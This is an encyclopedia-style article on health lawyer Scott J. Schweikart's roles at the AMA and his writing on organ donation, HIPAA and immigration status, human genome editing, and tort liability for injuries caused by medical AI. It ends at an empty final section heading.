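# Scott J. Schweikart: Health Lawyer, Bioethicist and Legal Editor of the AMA Journal of Ethics

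## Who is Scott Schweikart, and what has he done at the American Medical Association?

Scott J. Schweikart is an American lawyer and bioethicist who has worked for the American Medical Association (AMA), the national professional association of US physicians. He did research for the council that writes the AMA's reports on medical ethics, and he was legal editor of the AMA Journal of Ethics. Readers outside the AMA are most likely to know him from his short legal articles. Several are about human genome editing, and two, from 2019 and 2021, are about who should pay when a medical AI system injures a patient.

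### Education and early career

Schweikart has a BA from Washington University in St. Louis, a law degree (JD) from Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland and a master's degree in bioethics (MBE) from the University of Pennsylvania. The author note to his *Should Immigration Status Information Be Considered Protected Health Information?* (2019) lists these degrees, as do the notes to his later articles. Before joining the AMA, he practiced law in Chicago and worked as an attorney editor and reference attorney at Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal research databases. An undated Thomson Reuters author page, *Scott Schweikart*, confirms the main points.

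The notes and the page do not give the year of any degree or job, or show whether he practiced law before he worked in publishing. They also do not name his law firm or field of practice.

### The council and the Code of Medical Ethics

Schweikart worked for the Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs (CEJA), the AMA body that writes reports on medical ethics and maintains the association's Code of Medical Ethics. His author notes describe him as a research associate for the council, which is a staff job. He was not one of the nine council members the AMA listed for its 2025 interim meeting, who included a resident physician and a medical student. The AMA also listed a secretary, Amber Comer.

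CEJA writes reports each year, but a report becomes official AMA policy only when the House of Delegates, the AMA's voting assembly, approves it, as Bioethics Today's *American Medical Association* explains. The American Medical Association's *Reports of the Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs* (2025) describes this process for a report on extending the Code's guidance to health care systems. The council's chair, Jeremy Lazarus, presented the report at the annual meeting, and a reference committee, which hears comments before the full House votes, held a hearing. The House then adopted the recommendations and "filed" the remainder, putting the supporting argument on record without making it policy.

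The Code dates from 1847 and is a professional association's statement of how physicians ought to behave. Its opening principles "are not laws, but standards of conduct", according to the American Medical Association's *AMA Code of Medical Ethics*. Legislatures, regulators and courts, by contrast, make law and can back it with fines, damages or prison. So a physician can act unethically under the Code without breaking any law, and a House vote on a CEJA report does not change what an injured patient can claim in court.

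### The journal and its Health Law section

Schweikart's other post was at the AMA Journal of Ethics, which the AMA launched in 1999 as *Virtual Mentor*, according to Retraction Watch's *AMA ethics journal shutters after 26 years*. The journal was free and online only, and each monthly issue covered one theme through clinical cases with expert commentary, articles on policy, law and education, and work from the health humanities. Its intended readers were students and clinicians, and medical students and residents helped produce it as editorial fellows. Its website drew more than 3.1 million visits in 2024, by the journal's own count.

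The AMA published both the journal and the Code, but only the Code is AMA policy. The journal's editor in chief had full authority over its content. Still, the journal and the council have had some people in common. Comer, the council's secretary in 2025, also appeared on the journal's masthead, and Arthur Derse, a council member that year, has sat on the journal's editorial board.

Health Law was a regular section of the *AMA Journal of Ethics* that published articles, usually by lawyers, on legal questions that bore on patient care, research or health policy. Schweikart was one of several contributors. In December 2015, the section ran an article by Richard Weinmeyer on proposed changes to the Common Rule, the federal regulations that protect human research subjects. In the March 2020 issue, *Wielding Organizational Influence in Health Care*, Rachel Kogan and colleagues wrote for the section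 about legal ways to limit harm to patients when clinicians refuse care on grounds of conscience. Schweikart's own contributions include *Reexamining the Flawed Legal Basis of the “Dead Donor Rule”* (2020), on organ donation. His piece on immigration status ran elsewhere in the journal, as a commentary on a case.

The AMA Journal of Ethics generally sent solicited manuscripts through double-blind peer review, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's names. It lists a few exceptions, such as editorials, but Health Law articles are not one of them. Reviewers therefore probably saw Schweikart's articles, though the journal may have handled work by its own editors differently.

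It is harder to establish what a legal editor did. The masthead of the AMA Journal of Ethics, undated but no later than July 2024, doesn't include that title. It lists Schweikart as one of three contributing editors and another lawyer, Leonard Nelson, as editorial counsel, but doesn't describe anyone's duties. According to the journal's instructions for authors, the editor in chief and the managing editor made the final decisions on a manuscript's content.

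The journal has since closed. Its editor in chief announced in *From the Editor in Chief* (2025) that it would publish nothing new after December 2025 but that its archive, which includes Schweikart's articles, would stay free to read.

### His job titles, and what remains unknown

The best evidence for the positions Schweikart has held is the author notes on his own writing. These accompany the two articles already mentioned, *What Is Prudent Governance of Human Genome Editing?* (2019), and a post on a Harvard Law School blog, *Regulation of Human Genome Editing in the Dawn of the CRISPR Era*. The masthead covers later years, and two lists show the editorial board of a separate periodical, the *Journal of Law, Medicine & Ethics*. The publisher's site, Cambridge Core, has one list (*Editorial board*), and the American Society of Law, Medicine & Ethics (ASLME) has the other (*Editorial Board*).

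| Date of the source | Source | Post at the AMA | Post at the AMA Journal of Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Schweikart, on immigration status | Senior research associate, CEJA | Legal editor |
| May 2019 (note may be later) | Schweikart, Harvard post | Senior policy analyst | Legal editor |
| December 2019 | Schweikart, on genome editing | Senior research associate, CEJA | Legal editor |
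| December 2020 | Schweikart, on organ donation | Senior research associate, CEJA | Legal editor |
| Undated, no later than July 2024 | AMA Journal of Ethics, masthead | None given | Contributing editor |
| Undated, no later than February 2025 | Cambridge Core | AMA, no title given | None given |
| Undated | ASLME | AMA, no title given | None given |

The Harvard entry does not fit the rest. If it was accurate when posted, Schweikart was a research associate in January 2019, a policy analyst in May and a research associate again by December, and his 2021 author note still gives the older title. A simpler explanation is that the blog keeps one biography per author and someone updated his after the post went up, which would mean he became a senior policy analyst later. But this is an inference, and the post doesn't show when his title changed.

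His start date at the AMA is also unknown. He held both posts by January 2019 and may have arrived well before that. Nothing on record shows that he succeeded Weinmeyer, who wrote for the Health Law section in 2015 and was also a senior research associate in the AMA's ethics group.

The two editorial board lists are the most recent records of Schweikart, and they give his affiliation as the AMA but not his role there. Neither is enough to confirm that he still works for the association in December 2026. The journal has closed, so he can no longer be editing new issues of it, whatever his last title there was.

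### Staff work and signed articles

Each journal article in the table ends with a notice that the opinions in it belong to the "author(s)" and may differ from the AMA's. The Harvard post carries a similar line. This is standard wording and doesn't indicate a quarrel between Schweikart and his employer. The optional plural in "author(s)" shows that the text is a template, and The Hastings Center's *Richard M. Weinmeyer, JD, MPhil* includes much the same sentence about Weinmeyer.

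The notice still matters, because his two kinds of work have different standing. A CEJA report comes from the council. The chair presents it, the delegates vote on it, and the 2025 report on health care systems has no staff researcher's name in its heading. Schweikart may have drafted parts of such reports during his years there, but the public record does not show which passages, if any, he wrote. His signed articles make his own arguments, which the delegates did not vote on.

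In a signed article on organ donation, Schweikart discusses the dead donor rule, which forbids surgeons to remove a vital organ before the donor is dead. He traces the rule's legal side to transplant surgeons' fear of prosecution. A doctor who withdraws life support can argue that this is an omission, which counts as homicide only where there was a clear duty to act. A surgeon who removes a heart has no such defense, and if the law regards the donor as alive, the operation itself may be a killing.

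Doctors and then lawmakers avoided the problem by widening the definition of death. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion. A 1980 model statute, which most states adopted, added the loss of all brain function to the traditional test of heartbeat and breathing. Because brain-dead donors were then legally dead, removing their organs could not be homicide.

Schweikart objects that this shortcut let the demand for organs help shape the definition of death. It also shuts out some dying people who want to donate. He cites a patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, who asked to donate his organs before doctors withdrew life support. The hospital's lawyers refused, and by the time the man died his organs were unusable. Schweikart proposes that the law consider a category of medically justifiable homicide,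 limited to specific situations and based on the patient's informed consent. He points out that the law already excuses some killings, such as those in self-defense.

Defenders of the rule worry that abandoning it would frighten people away from donating organs. Schweikart responds by citing survey research that found strong support for removing organs from patients in an irreversible coma, even when the removal causes death. This is some evidence against the worry, but approving of a scenario in a survey is very different from registering as a donor. Schweikart also does not draft the exception he wants. The reform is his own proposal, not the AMA's position on organ donation.

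The commentary on immigration status stays closer to existing law. It responds to a fictional case in which a hospital employee helps immigration officers find an undocumented man having surgery for a brain tumor, and the officers arrest him as he leaves. Schweikart asks whether a patient's immigration status is "protected health information" under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal law that restricts what hospitals may disclose about patients. To qualify, information must identify the patient, come from a source such as a health care provider, and relate to the patient's health or care, or to payment for it. He thinks only the link to health is in real dispute.

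Schweikart cites clinical evidence to link immigration status to health. In a study of undocumented Mexican immigrants in the United States, 23% had a mental disorder, and the researchers described stresses of undocumented life, such as fear of deportation, that may raise the risk. Clinicians therefore have a medical reason to ask about status, and he argues that the answer becomes health information, which a hospital may release only with the patient's authorization or under a valid exception. In his view, the exception for crimes on the premises gives immigration officers little help, because seeking treatment is not a crime and the exception permits disclosure but does not require it. He concedes that a statute ordering hospitals to report patients could change this conclusion. Arizona legislators introduced such a bill in 2013, but it failed.

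The argument is careful, but its central step is open to challenge. Immigration status is a risk factor across a population, but it does not obviously follow that one person's status is information about that person's health. Under the federal guidance Schweikart relies on, identifying details such as a name or address are not necessarily protected by themselves. He acknowledges that no court had ruled on the point, yet he tells hospitals that the "simple answer" to whether they may disclose status is no. The fictional case does not really test his claim. The officers already had a deportation order, and the employee gave them the man's room number, clinical condition, surgery date and expected discharge date. A hospital could be in trouble for disclosing those details whether or not immigration status counts as health information.

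## What has he argued about human genome editing?

Schweikart wrote three pieces on human genome editing between 2019 and 2021, after the first children with edited genomes, twin girls, were born in China in 2018. He takes nearly the same position in all three, arguing that governments should move slowly because nobody knows how large the risks are and some of the consequences could outlast the patient.

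He began with the May 2019 post on the Harvard Law School blog, written for an online symposium that accompanied a conference on new genetic technologies. That December, he published an article in the Health Law section of a theme issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics (2019). He discussed prudent governance on the journal's podcast the same month, according to the AMA's *Human genome editing is here. How should it be governed?* The longest of his three written pieces is *Global Regulation of Germline Genome Editing* (2021), an essay for a law review at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles. Professor Cesare Romano had invited him to a symposium there on creating a global regime for germline modification.

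### Somatic and germline editing

CRISPR, the tool behind the twins' edits, comes from a defense that bacteria use against viruses. A guide RNA leads an enzyme, often Cas9, to a chosen place in the genome, where the enzyme cuts both strands of the DNA. When the cell rejoins the ends, it often drops a few letters, which can switch the gene off. If researchers supply a matching piece of DNA, the cell may copy from it during the repair, which comes closer to replacing the gene. Older tools could edit genes, but researchers had to engineer a protein for each target, which was slow and expensive.

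Most of Schweikart's case for caution is about germline genome editing, which alters embryos, eggs or sperm, so the change can pass to later generations. In somatic editing, doctors can use CRISPR on ordinary body cells, such as a patient's immune cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

### Why he wants caution

In the Harvard post, Schweikart notes that CRISPR sometimes edits the wrong part of the genome, which could injure a patient, and that the full extent of this risk is unclear. Damage from somatic editing is generally limited to the patient, and he thinks national regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration can oversee such editing as they do other treatments. But a germline change can pass to descendants, cross borders with them and eventually influence human evolution. Because the risk is uncertain and the consequences could be so broad, he concludes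 that germline editing calls for caution and, ideally, global regulation.

Schweikart writes that world politics makes a true global framework for human genome editing unlikely, but that the ideal may still persuade people in individual countries to write more cautious rules. Each country that does so lowers the chance of worldwide harm. He also calls a temporary moratorium on clinical germline editing prudent.

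Schweikart's argument is weakest where it moves from edits being heritable to their spreading worldwide. A person with one edited copy of a gene has an even chance of passing it to each child, so an edit in one family would not reach much of humanity for a very long time, if ever. In the Loyola essay, Schweikart brings up gene drives, which copy an edit onto the partner chromosome so that all the offspring inherit it. Gene drives would spread an edit much faster, but he acknowledges that most discussion of them concerns insects, and editing a human embryo does not require one. His worry is more convincing if many parents in many countries edit embryos.

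His evidence that the risks are unknown is stronger. The twins' edit altered a gene called CCR5, and later research linked the same alteration to smarter mice and to better recovery from strokes in people. The edit may therefore have affected the girls' brains, which was not its purpose. Such a side effect might even be welcome, but it shows how little anyone could predict about what the edit would do.

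### Asilomar and the German Ethics Council

In his December 2019 article, Schweikart offers regulators two models for putting caution into practice. One dates from the 1970s, after scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford was using it with a virus that causes tumors, and other scientists feared that such work could turn harmless microbes into dangerous ones that antibiotics could not kill. Researchers around the world paused these experiments. In 1975 Berg and others held a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, where participants agreed to lift the pause and adopt safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health later based its official guidelines on these rules.

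Some critics object that because most people at Asilomar were scientists in the field, the discussion focused on technical safety and neglected ethics and politics. Schweikart quotes Berg and Maxine Singer's defense that time was short and public health was more urgent. But he also praises later expert bodies for including lawyers, ethicists and economists, so he seems to accept the criticism.

He disagrees outright with other critics, who say Asilomar was not a success because the dangers it guarded against never appeared. In 1975 the risk could have been anything from negligible to severe, and some participants already thought it might prove low. He argues that the participants were right to start cautiously and to keep the rules open to change as they learned more. He grants that today's fears about genome editing may turn out to be just as overblown.

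This is a good answer to hindsight, but it leaves open how much caution is enough, since almost any new technology has unknown risks. Delay also harms families with serious genetic diseases. Schweikart mentions the benefits of treatment but does not estimate how much these families would lose by waiting.

His other, more recent model is the approach of the German Ethics Council, a national advisory body that in May 2019 recommended an internationally binding moratorium on human germline editing, with regular reviews. The council thought editing could become permissible once it was safe and effective enough, but also wanted to judge it by concepts such as human dignity, justice and solidarity. It proposed an international agency to assess the scientific, legal and social questions. Schweikart thinks this approach improves on Asilomar. He writes that, without a binding agreement, a real international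 consensus along these lines would probably be the best way to reduce the risk worldwide.

The two models are less compatible than he suggests. Asilomar ended a pause, and researchers working under the new rules could then find out whether the fears were justified. A moratorium on births from edited embryos would keep researchers from gathering the most direct evidence of how edited people and their descendants fare. They could still learn from animals and from embryos in the laboratory. But in the Loyola essay, Schweikart cites a warning by Amy Gutmann and Jonathan Moreno that a harmful change in the human germline could take decades or centuries to become pronounced. He does not explain what evidence should be enough to end a moratorium if harm could take that long to appear.

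### The four principles of bioethics

The Loyola essay analyzes the ethics more fully than the 2019 pieces. Schweikart uses the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made famous in bioethics: autonomy, non-maleficence (doing no harm), beneficence (acting for the benefit of others) and justice.

Respecting autonomy is straightforward when an adult agrees to somatic editing. But future generations cannot consent to changes in the genomes they will inherit, and Schweikart writes that this arguably violates their autonomy. He also gives the opposing view of the bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who called the consent argument a "red herring" in 2003. She reasoned that people who do not yet exist have no autonomy to violate.

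Schweikart does not refute Macklin but cites scholars who do see a problem, including Alta Charo, who suggests that children might feel less free after learning that someone else chose some of their traits. Macklin's objection does not apply to Charo's concern, which is about a living person's experience rather than the missing consent of someone unborn. Charo's claim is also more limited, because a child might instead be grateful. Parents have their own interest in having a child free of a disease.

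Non-maleficence and beneficence require weighing harms against benefits. Schweikart notes that the line between treatment and enhancement is unclear, though people often try to simplify the weighing by approving of the first and distrusting the second. Protection against HIV, for instance, changes a healthy person but serves a medical purpose. He also rejects genetic essentialism, the idea that genes alone make people who they are, and warns that it can lead to overregulation.

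Macklin's other objection is more serious for Schweikart. She thought opponents of germline intervention were inventing a "fanciful array of worst case scenarios" to make the harms seem to outweigh the benefits. Schweikart reports this in a footnote but doesn't answer it, although his own case depends on possible harms that nobody can yet measure. He comes closest to a reply in his defense of Asilomar, where he argues that a danger may justify temporary precautions even if it later proves unreal. That argument works for specific dangers backed by some evidence, such as edits in the wrong place, but it gives much weaker support to his claim about human evolution.

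On justice, he worries that only wealthy families could afford edited genes, which would widen existing inequalities. Even therapeutic editing could have this effect. If richer families edited out inherited diseases, conditions that once affected all classes could become a sign of being poor or living in the wrong country. He also cites a concern that once genetic conditions seemed avoidable, people might lose sympathy for those who have them, and legal protection for them might weaken.

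Schweikart concludes that all four principles are relevant and must be weighed, but he does not rank them or say how to resolve conflicts between them.

### What human rights law could add

Because the consequences could be global, Schweikart looks to international human rights law, which shares bioethics' concern with autonomy and dignity. His main example is the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a Council of Europe treaty that he describes as the only legally binding international treaty in bioethics. He also calls it the European Convention of Human Rights, which is a separate, older treaty. Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. It therefore bans germline editing even to prevent disease. It also sets no safety standard that would end the ban, so it is stricter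 than the reviewable moratorium he favored in 2019. Britain and Germany had not signed the convention when he wrote.

He then discusses three declarations by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The 1997 declaration on the human genome describes the genome as the symbolic heritage of humanity and links it to human dignity. Schweikart mistakenly writes that it does not specifically mention germline modification. Article 24, the passage most relevant to his subject, gives "germ-line interventions" as an example of practices that could be contrary to human dignity.

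Appeals to dignity can also harm the people they are meant to protect. If human rights depend on having an unaltered human genome, someone might argue that an edited child has a weaker claim to them. Schweikart counters this with UNESCO's 2003 declaration on genetic data, which rejects reducing a person's identity to genetic characteristics. He reads it as supporting equal dignity for everyone, even people whose genes have been altered. The 2005 declaration on bioethics is broader and covers principles such as consent, privacy and fair access to health care.

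He is frank about the limits of this body of law:

- Countries such as the United States, China and India are unlikely to agree on a binding treaty. Declarations are easier to adopt, but they bind nobody.
- Enforcement of human rights law is already poor, and courts may not adopt the reasoning of bioethicists.
- In the United States, a treaty imposing a moratorium could conflict with constitutional rights to reproductive liberty. (The Supreme Court has since weakened the precedents behind this point, by ending the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.)
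- Cultures differ over autonomy. Some treat consent as an individual's decision, while others give the family or community a much larger part.
- Governments may have little control over "biohackers" who buy CRISPR kits and experiment at home.

Home kits are a poor example for an essay on the germline, because a heritable human edit requires eggs, sperm or embryos, and usually a fertility laboratory. The other limits are serious, and Schweikart does not claim to have solved them. He still concludes that human rights law is "the correct body of law" to guide genome editing and is worth the effort to strengthen.

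His argument supports international cooperation better than it supports this choice of law. Worldwide consequences are a reason for countries to act together, but they could do so through a scientific agency like the one the German council proposed. The human rights texts also don't settle the main question, because people can invoke dignity both to forbid germline editing and to protect those born from it.

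### His other health law articles

In *Constitutional Regulation of Speech (and False Beliefs) in Health Care*, Schweikart (2018) asked when American governments may control what clinicians tell patients. He argued that the state should restrict clinicians' false scientific claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, and should not force clinicians to repeat the state's own false claims. He supported court decisions upholding bans on conversion therapy for minors. He also sided with judges who struck down a South Dakota law that made doctors tell women that abortion increased the risk of suicide, although the full appeals court later reversed their decision.

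One objection is that medical consensus can be wrong. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress, so a physician who prescribed antibiotics for them would have seemed to hold a false belief until researchers proved that bacteria were the cause. Schweikart's answer, much like his view of Asilomar, is that regulators should follow the best available evidence and change course when it changes. The article treats the protection of "professional speech" as an open question for the Supreme Court but does not discuss *NIFLA v. Becerra*, decided that June, in which the Court declined to recognize professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

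He was still writing for the journal in March 2023, when the AMA Journal of Ethics (2023) published his piece on the Code of Medical Ethics' opinions related to clinicians in government. Wendy Parmet and Claudia Haupt, whose work on professional speech he had relied on in 2018, wrote the Health Law article in that issue.

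## How did he come to write about AI liability, and what does he argue?

In two articles on medical AI, Schweikart argues that American tort law, which developed around human mistakes, will often fail injured patients when nobody can explain what an AI system did. He wrote the first with a law student in 2019 and the second alone in 2021.

### How the articles came about

*Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?* (Sullivan and Schweikart, 2019) appeared in the Health Law section of the AMA Journal of Ethics, where Schweikart was legal editor. The February 2019 issue was about AI in health care. The journal may simply have needed a legal article for that theme, but this is a guess.

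Hannah R. Sullivan was a second-year law student at DePaul University, where she held a health law fellowship, and also worked for CEJA as a "legal scholar". According to a note, she and Schweikart contributed equally, so the 2019 argument is equally hers. Their reference list shows that they were consulting sources by August 2018, nine months before his earliest known piece on genome editing.

The second article, *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?* (Schweikart, 2021), followed an invitation to a symposium at the University of Minnesota Law School. Schweikart thanks the school for the invitation in his first footnote. A February 2020 notice, *Law and Policy of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2020), gives the symposium's date as March 27, 2020, and lists a panel on civil liability. In mid-March, the pandemic closed the school's classrooms. The school's magazine,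 Minnesota Law (2020), reports that staff moved speaker events online, but it is unclear whether the symposium was one of them or took place at all. The article appeared a year later in a regular issue of the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology (2021), alongside pieces on farm animals and telemedicine.

Neither article says why he took up the subject. His 2019 author note mentions only general interests in health law, health policy and bioethics.

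### A misread mammogram under existing law

To illustrate the problem, Sullivan and Schweikart describe a black-box AI system that helps read a mammogram and injures a patient by suggesting the wrong diagnosis. They don't return to this example, but it is a good test of their argument. Suppose the system reports no cancer, a radiologist employed by a hospital accepts the result, and the tumor grows for a year before anyone finds it.

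The system is a black box because it is a deep neural network, a program with thousands of simulated neurons connected in layers. It learns from a large set of earlier scans to find patterns that go with cancer. What it has learned is spread across all those connections, so neither the radiologist nor the developer can tell why it classified this scan as clear.

The patient's most obvious claim is for malpractice against the radiologist. She must prove that the radiologist owed her a duty, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and caused her an injury for which the law gives damages. Courts rely on expert witnesses to say what a reasonable physician would have done, and the experts rely largely on professional custom, which may not exist yet for a new technology. Schweikart quotes two lawyers, Danny Tobey and Allie Cohen, on the physician's dilemma: "Is the machine malfunctioning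 or is it seeing further?" A radiologist could be at fault for trusting the system too much or, once such systems outperform people, for ignoring one that was right.

Causation is the other difficulty. The law generally holds people responsible only for results that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and Schweikart follows the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee in arguing that even the creators of a black-box system may not foresee what it will do. This overstates the problem, because courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Anyone who uses a system to check scans for cancer should expect it to miss some cancers, even if nobody could have predicted which scans it would misread.

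The black box also matters less to a claim against the radiologist than the articles suggest. Another radiologist can look at the same mammogram and testify that the tumor was plain to see, without knowing anything about the software. If no careful radiologist could have seen it, the patient would probably have lost the same claim before AI existed. Schweikart even cites the investor Vijay Pande's argument that human intelligence is a black box too, since people cannot fully explain how they reach their conclusions. Courts already deal with this in malpractice cases by comparing physicians with their peers, although a physician, unlike the software, can also answer questions in court.

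A hospital can be vicariously liable under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, which makes an employer pay for the negligence of employees acting within the scope of their jobs. If the radiologist was negligent, the hospital is liable too. If the radiologist was careful and only the software went wrong, the patient would have to persuade a court to treat the software as the hospital's agent, meaning someone who acts under the hospital's control. Both articles argue that control weakens as machines become more autonomous, and Schweikart concluded in 2021 that a hospital could not be vicariously liable for a fully autonomous system.

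But he also says that most medical AI is "augmented" intelligence rather than autonomous. Like the mammogram reader here, it advises a physician, who makes the decision. His argument about lost control therefore applies mainly to systems that hospitals were not yet using much. The 2019 article also mentions that a hospital can be negligent in its own right, for example by failing to maintain adequate equipment. That looks like a promising claim against a hospital that bought an unreliable AI system, but the article doesn't apply it to AI at this point.

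**Products liability.** The patient could instead sue the developer, claiming that the system's design, manufacture or warnings were defective. The black box is a much bigger obstacle here, because a wrong answer does not by itself prove a defect, and she cannot inspect the system's reasoning to find one. It may also be hard to identify who made the product, because different companies may have built its parts in different places, years apart and without coordination.

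The legal test for a defective design makes her case even harder. A prescription drug or device has a defective design only if its risks outweigh its benefits so much that reasonable providers would not prescribe it to "any class of patients". A system that helps most women would not be defective under this test, even if it failed her. Both articles quote the test but do not apply it to AI, although it may be a greater barrier than the opacity they emphasize.

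The authors also doubted in 2019 that software was the right kind of product. They wrote that only the hardware would count as a medical device, because software merely gives information to a professional who makes the final decision. By 2021 Schweikart treated this as an open question, citing Jessica Allain, who compares such software to a textbook but adds that its recommendations clearly affect patients.

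### Can the patient sue the developer at all?

Sullivan and Schweikart claim that an injured patient "cannot sue a manufacturer directly" because of the learned intermediary doctrine. This rule treats the physician as an expert who stands between the manufacturer and the patient. The manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by telling the physician about a product's risks, and the physician must then tell the patient.

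Their claim is too broad. The doctrine concerns warnings, so a patient can still sue over a defective design or a manufacturing fault. The article itself says that device manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defects, which would mean little if patients could never sue them. In the mammogram case, if the developer had warned the hospital that its system often misses tumors in dense breast tissue, the doctrine would probably defeat a claim that the developer should have warned the patient too. It would not protect a developer that hid the problem from the hospital.

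In 2021 Schweikart wrote that the doctrine may protect manufacturers from failure-to-warn claims over risks they have disclosed. He then quoted Allain's broader version, that it stops patients from suing device manufacturers directly, without mentioning that the two conflict. He also made the useful point about telemedicine that if a physician deals with patients only through online messages, the physician's warning starts to resemble a label, and there is less reason to let the manufacturer rely on it.

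He says little about a more serious barrier, federal preemption. Federal law forbids states to impose requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Supreme Court has held that this blocks some state lawsuits over design and manufacture. Schweikart explains preemption in a footnote, then says that the article will not examine regulatory complications in detail. The omission matters because a patient may have no products liability claim if the software is not a device, and federal law may block her claim if it is.

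### What the 2021 article adds

The second article is about three times as long as the first and gives the patient more ways to argue her case. One is informed consent, the physician's duty to tell patients about the important risks, benefits and alternatives of a treatment. Schweikart repeats a question from the legal scholar Nicholson Price about what "informed" can mean when nobody knows exactly how a recommendation came about. He also borrows three situations from Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, in which silence about AI might support a lawsuit:

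- The physician uses AI to make up for a lack of experience and does not tell the patient.
- The patient does not know that AI is doing part of the work she expected the physician to do.
- The physician has an undisclosed financial interest in the AI system.

These claims would help few patients like the one in the example. She would normally have to show that she would have refused the AI reading if she had known about it, and that refusing would have led someone to find the tumor earlier.

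She has a better argument if the system's training data was poor. An AI system may work badly on groups missing from its training data. Schweikart cites a National Academy of Medicine book which reports that information on race and ethnicity is missing or wrong in more than 30 to 40 percent of records at most medical centers. He points out that bad data, unlike opacity, is not inherent in machine learning. Developers may choose poor data, and clinicians may choose to use a system on the wrong population. The patient might be able to prove such a choice from documents and test results, without explaining how the system read her scan. Schweikart doesn't say so, but this weakens his claim that opacity will make many cases impossible to prove.

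He also considers *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. The usual example is a sponge left inside a patient after surgery, which rarely happens unless someone was careless. Schweikart sees two problems with applying the doctrine to AI. First, a rare, unexplained error may not be the kind that normally results from negligence. Second, courts often look for a defendant who had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, but many parties share control of an AI system. The first problem alone would probably defeat the mammogram claim, because even careful radiologists sometimes miss cancers.

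### Three possible remedies

Both articles discuss the same three changes to the law, which other scholars had already proposed. Schweikart mostly brings these proposals together and applies them to medicine.

Under **AI personhood**, the patient would sue the AI system itself, and its compulsory insurance would pay. Schweikart notes that the law already treats corporations and ships as persons. The 2019 article suggests that the system's users might contribute to the insurance, and a footnote in the 2021 article mentions a policy paid for by the owner. In the mammogram case, the user and the owner could both be the hospital. Yet Schweikart concludes in 2021 that personhood would put most of the liability on developers, which doesn't follow unless the developers pay the premiums.

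The patient would still have to show that the system was negligent. David Vladeck, a law professor whose work Schweikart relies on for this remedy and the next, suggests judging a driverless car against the performance of other driverless cars. A court could likewise compare the mammogram reader with similar systems without knowing how any of them worked. This is a sensible way to deal with the black-box problem, but courts could make the same comparison in a lawsuit against the developer, so it is a weak reason to make software a legal person.

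**Common enterprise liability** is Vladeck's own proposal. The companies that worked on the same product would be jointly liable, and the patient would not have to show which of them was at fault. She could collect from any one of them and leave them to divide the bill. This would help her more than the other remedies, since she could recover even if the radiologist and every programmer had been careful.

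The two articles define the enterprise differently. In 2019 it includes everyone involved in the "use and implementation" of the system, so the hospital and even the radiologist could have to pay a share. In 2021 it covers the companies that design, program and manufacture the product. The difference is important for physicians, but Schweikart does not mention the change.

His case for this remedy over simpler ones is also incomplete. He rejects holding only the main manufacturer strictly liable (liable regardless of fault), partly because other companies' parts or code may have caused the harm. He also cites Bathaee's objection that strict liability cannot encourage precautions against dangers nobody can foresee. But common enterprise liability doesn't require proof of fault either, so the same objection applies. And as Schweikart acknowledges, courts have long divided liability among the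 makers of car parts, so they may not need a new doctrine for every product with many suppliers.

The third remedy is **a new standard of care**, which would require physicians and hospitals to check the AI they use. It comes from Price, whom the 2019 article misnames "Nicholas". Price is a University of Michigan law professor with a doctorate in biology, whose curriculum vitae lists articles on black-box medicine going back to 2015 (Price, 2025). Under this standard, physicians would check whether independent researchers had validated the algorithm and whether its developers were qualified, but Price does not expect them to look inside it.

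A physician's duty to check a recommendation would grow with the risk. Price suggests that a recommendation to give aspirin or extra monitoring might need no special inquiry, while one to give a high dose of a powerful drug or withhold treatment the patient would otherwise get might require some validation first. A clear mammogram probably belongs with the riskier decisions, because it can end the search for a cancer. Schweikart adds that physicians should find out what data went into a system and whether it suits their own patients.

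Under this standard the radiologist or the hospital would pay, usually through malpractice insurance, but only if they had failed to check the system properly. If they had checked it properly and it still missed the tumor, the patient would get nothing from them. Schweikart writes that all three remedies aim to give injured patients some course of redress, but this one helps only those who can prove carelessness. The standard would also be hard for individual radiologists to meet, because they may have neither the data nor the training to judge an algorithm. Hospitals are better able to do this, and the 2019 version of the proposal gives them that duty too.

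### How his position changed

Sullivan and Schweikart conclude that new legal solutions are "necessary", giving AI personhood and common enterprise liability as examples. Two years later, Schweikart expects some mix of all three remedies and calls a changed standard of care "possibly the most natural solution". The standard could change gradually as judges and professional bodies respond to what physicians do, without creating a new kind of legal person. This remedy would demand more of physicians than the others, though Schweikart worked for a physicians' association.

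The later position is more plausible. Neither article cites a court decision about an injury from medical AI, and in 2021 Schweikart quotes Price's remark that the tort landscape was still "largely theoretical". With so little evidence, the authors could not have known in 2019 that existing law would fail. But Schweikart still overstates the problem in 2021 when he writes that, without legal change, many claims will fail because causation will be "impossible to demonstrate". The mammogram case suggests that this danger is real for claims against developers but much smaller for claims against physicians who missed something a colleague would have seen.

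Following Sara Gerke and colleagues, he argues that the choice of remedies depends on what people think the problem is, and he does not say which mix would be best. People who worry that AI will injure patients may want to keep malpractice law as it is, to deter carelessness and compensate victims. Others, who think AI improves health overall, may worry more that fear of lawsuits will stop physicians from using it, and may want to move some of the liability elsewhere.

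Schweikart predicts that if society puts injured patients first, the next "battle" will be between AI developers and physicians over who should bear more of the liability. He expects personhood and common enterprise liability to favor physicians, and a new standard of care to favor developers. The forecast is reasonable, but he gives no timetable beyond "the coming decades" and does not say which side is likely to win. He also leaves out hospitals, which choose and buy many of these systems, employ many of the physicians who use them, and could have to pay under any of his three remedies.

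## How do his claims about medical AI and tort law stand in 2026?

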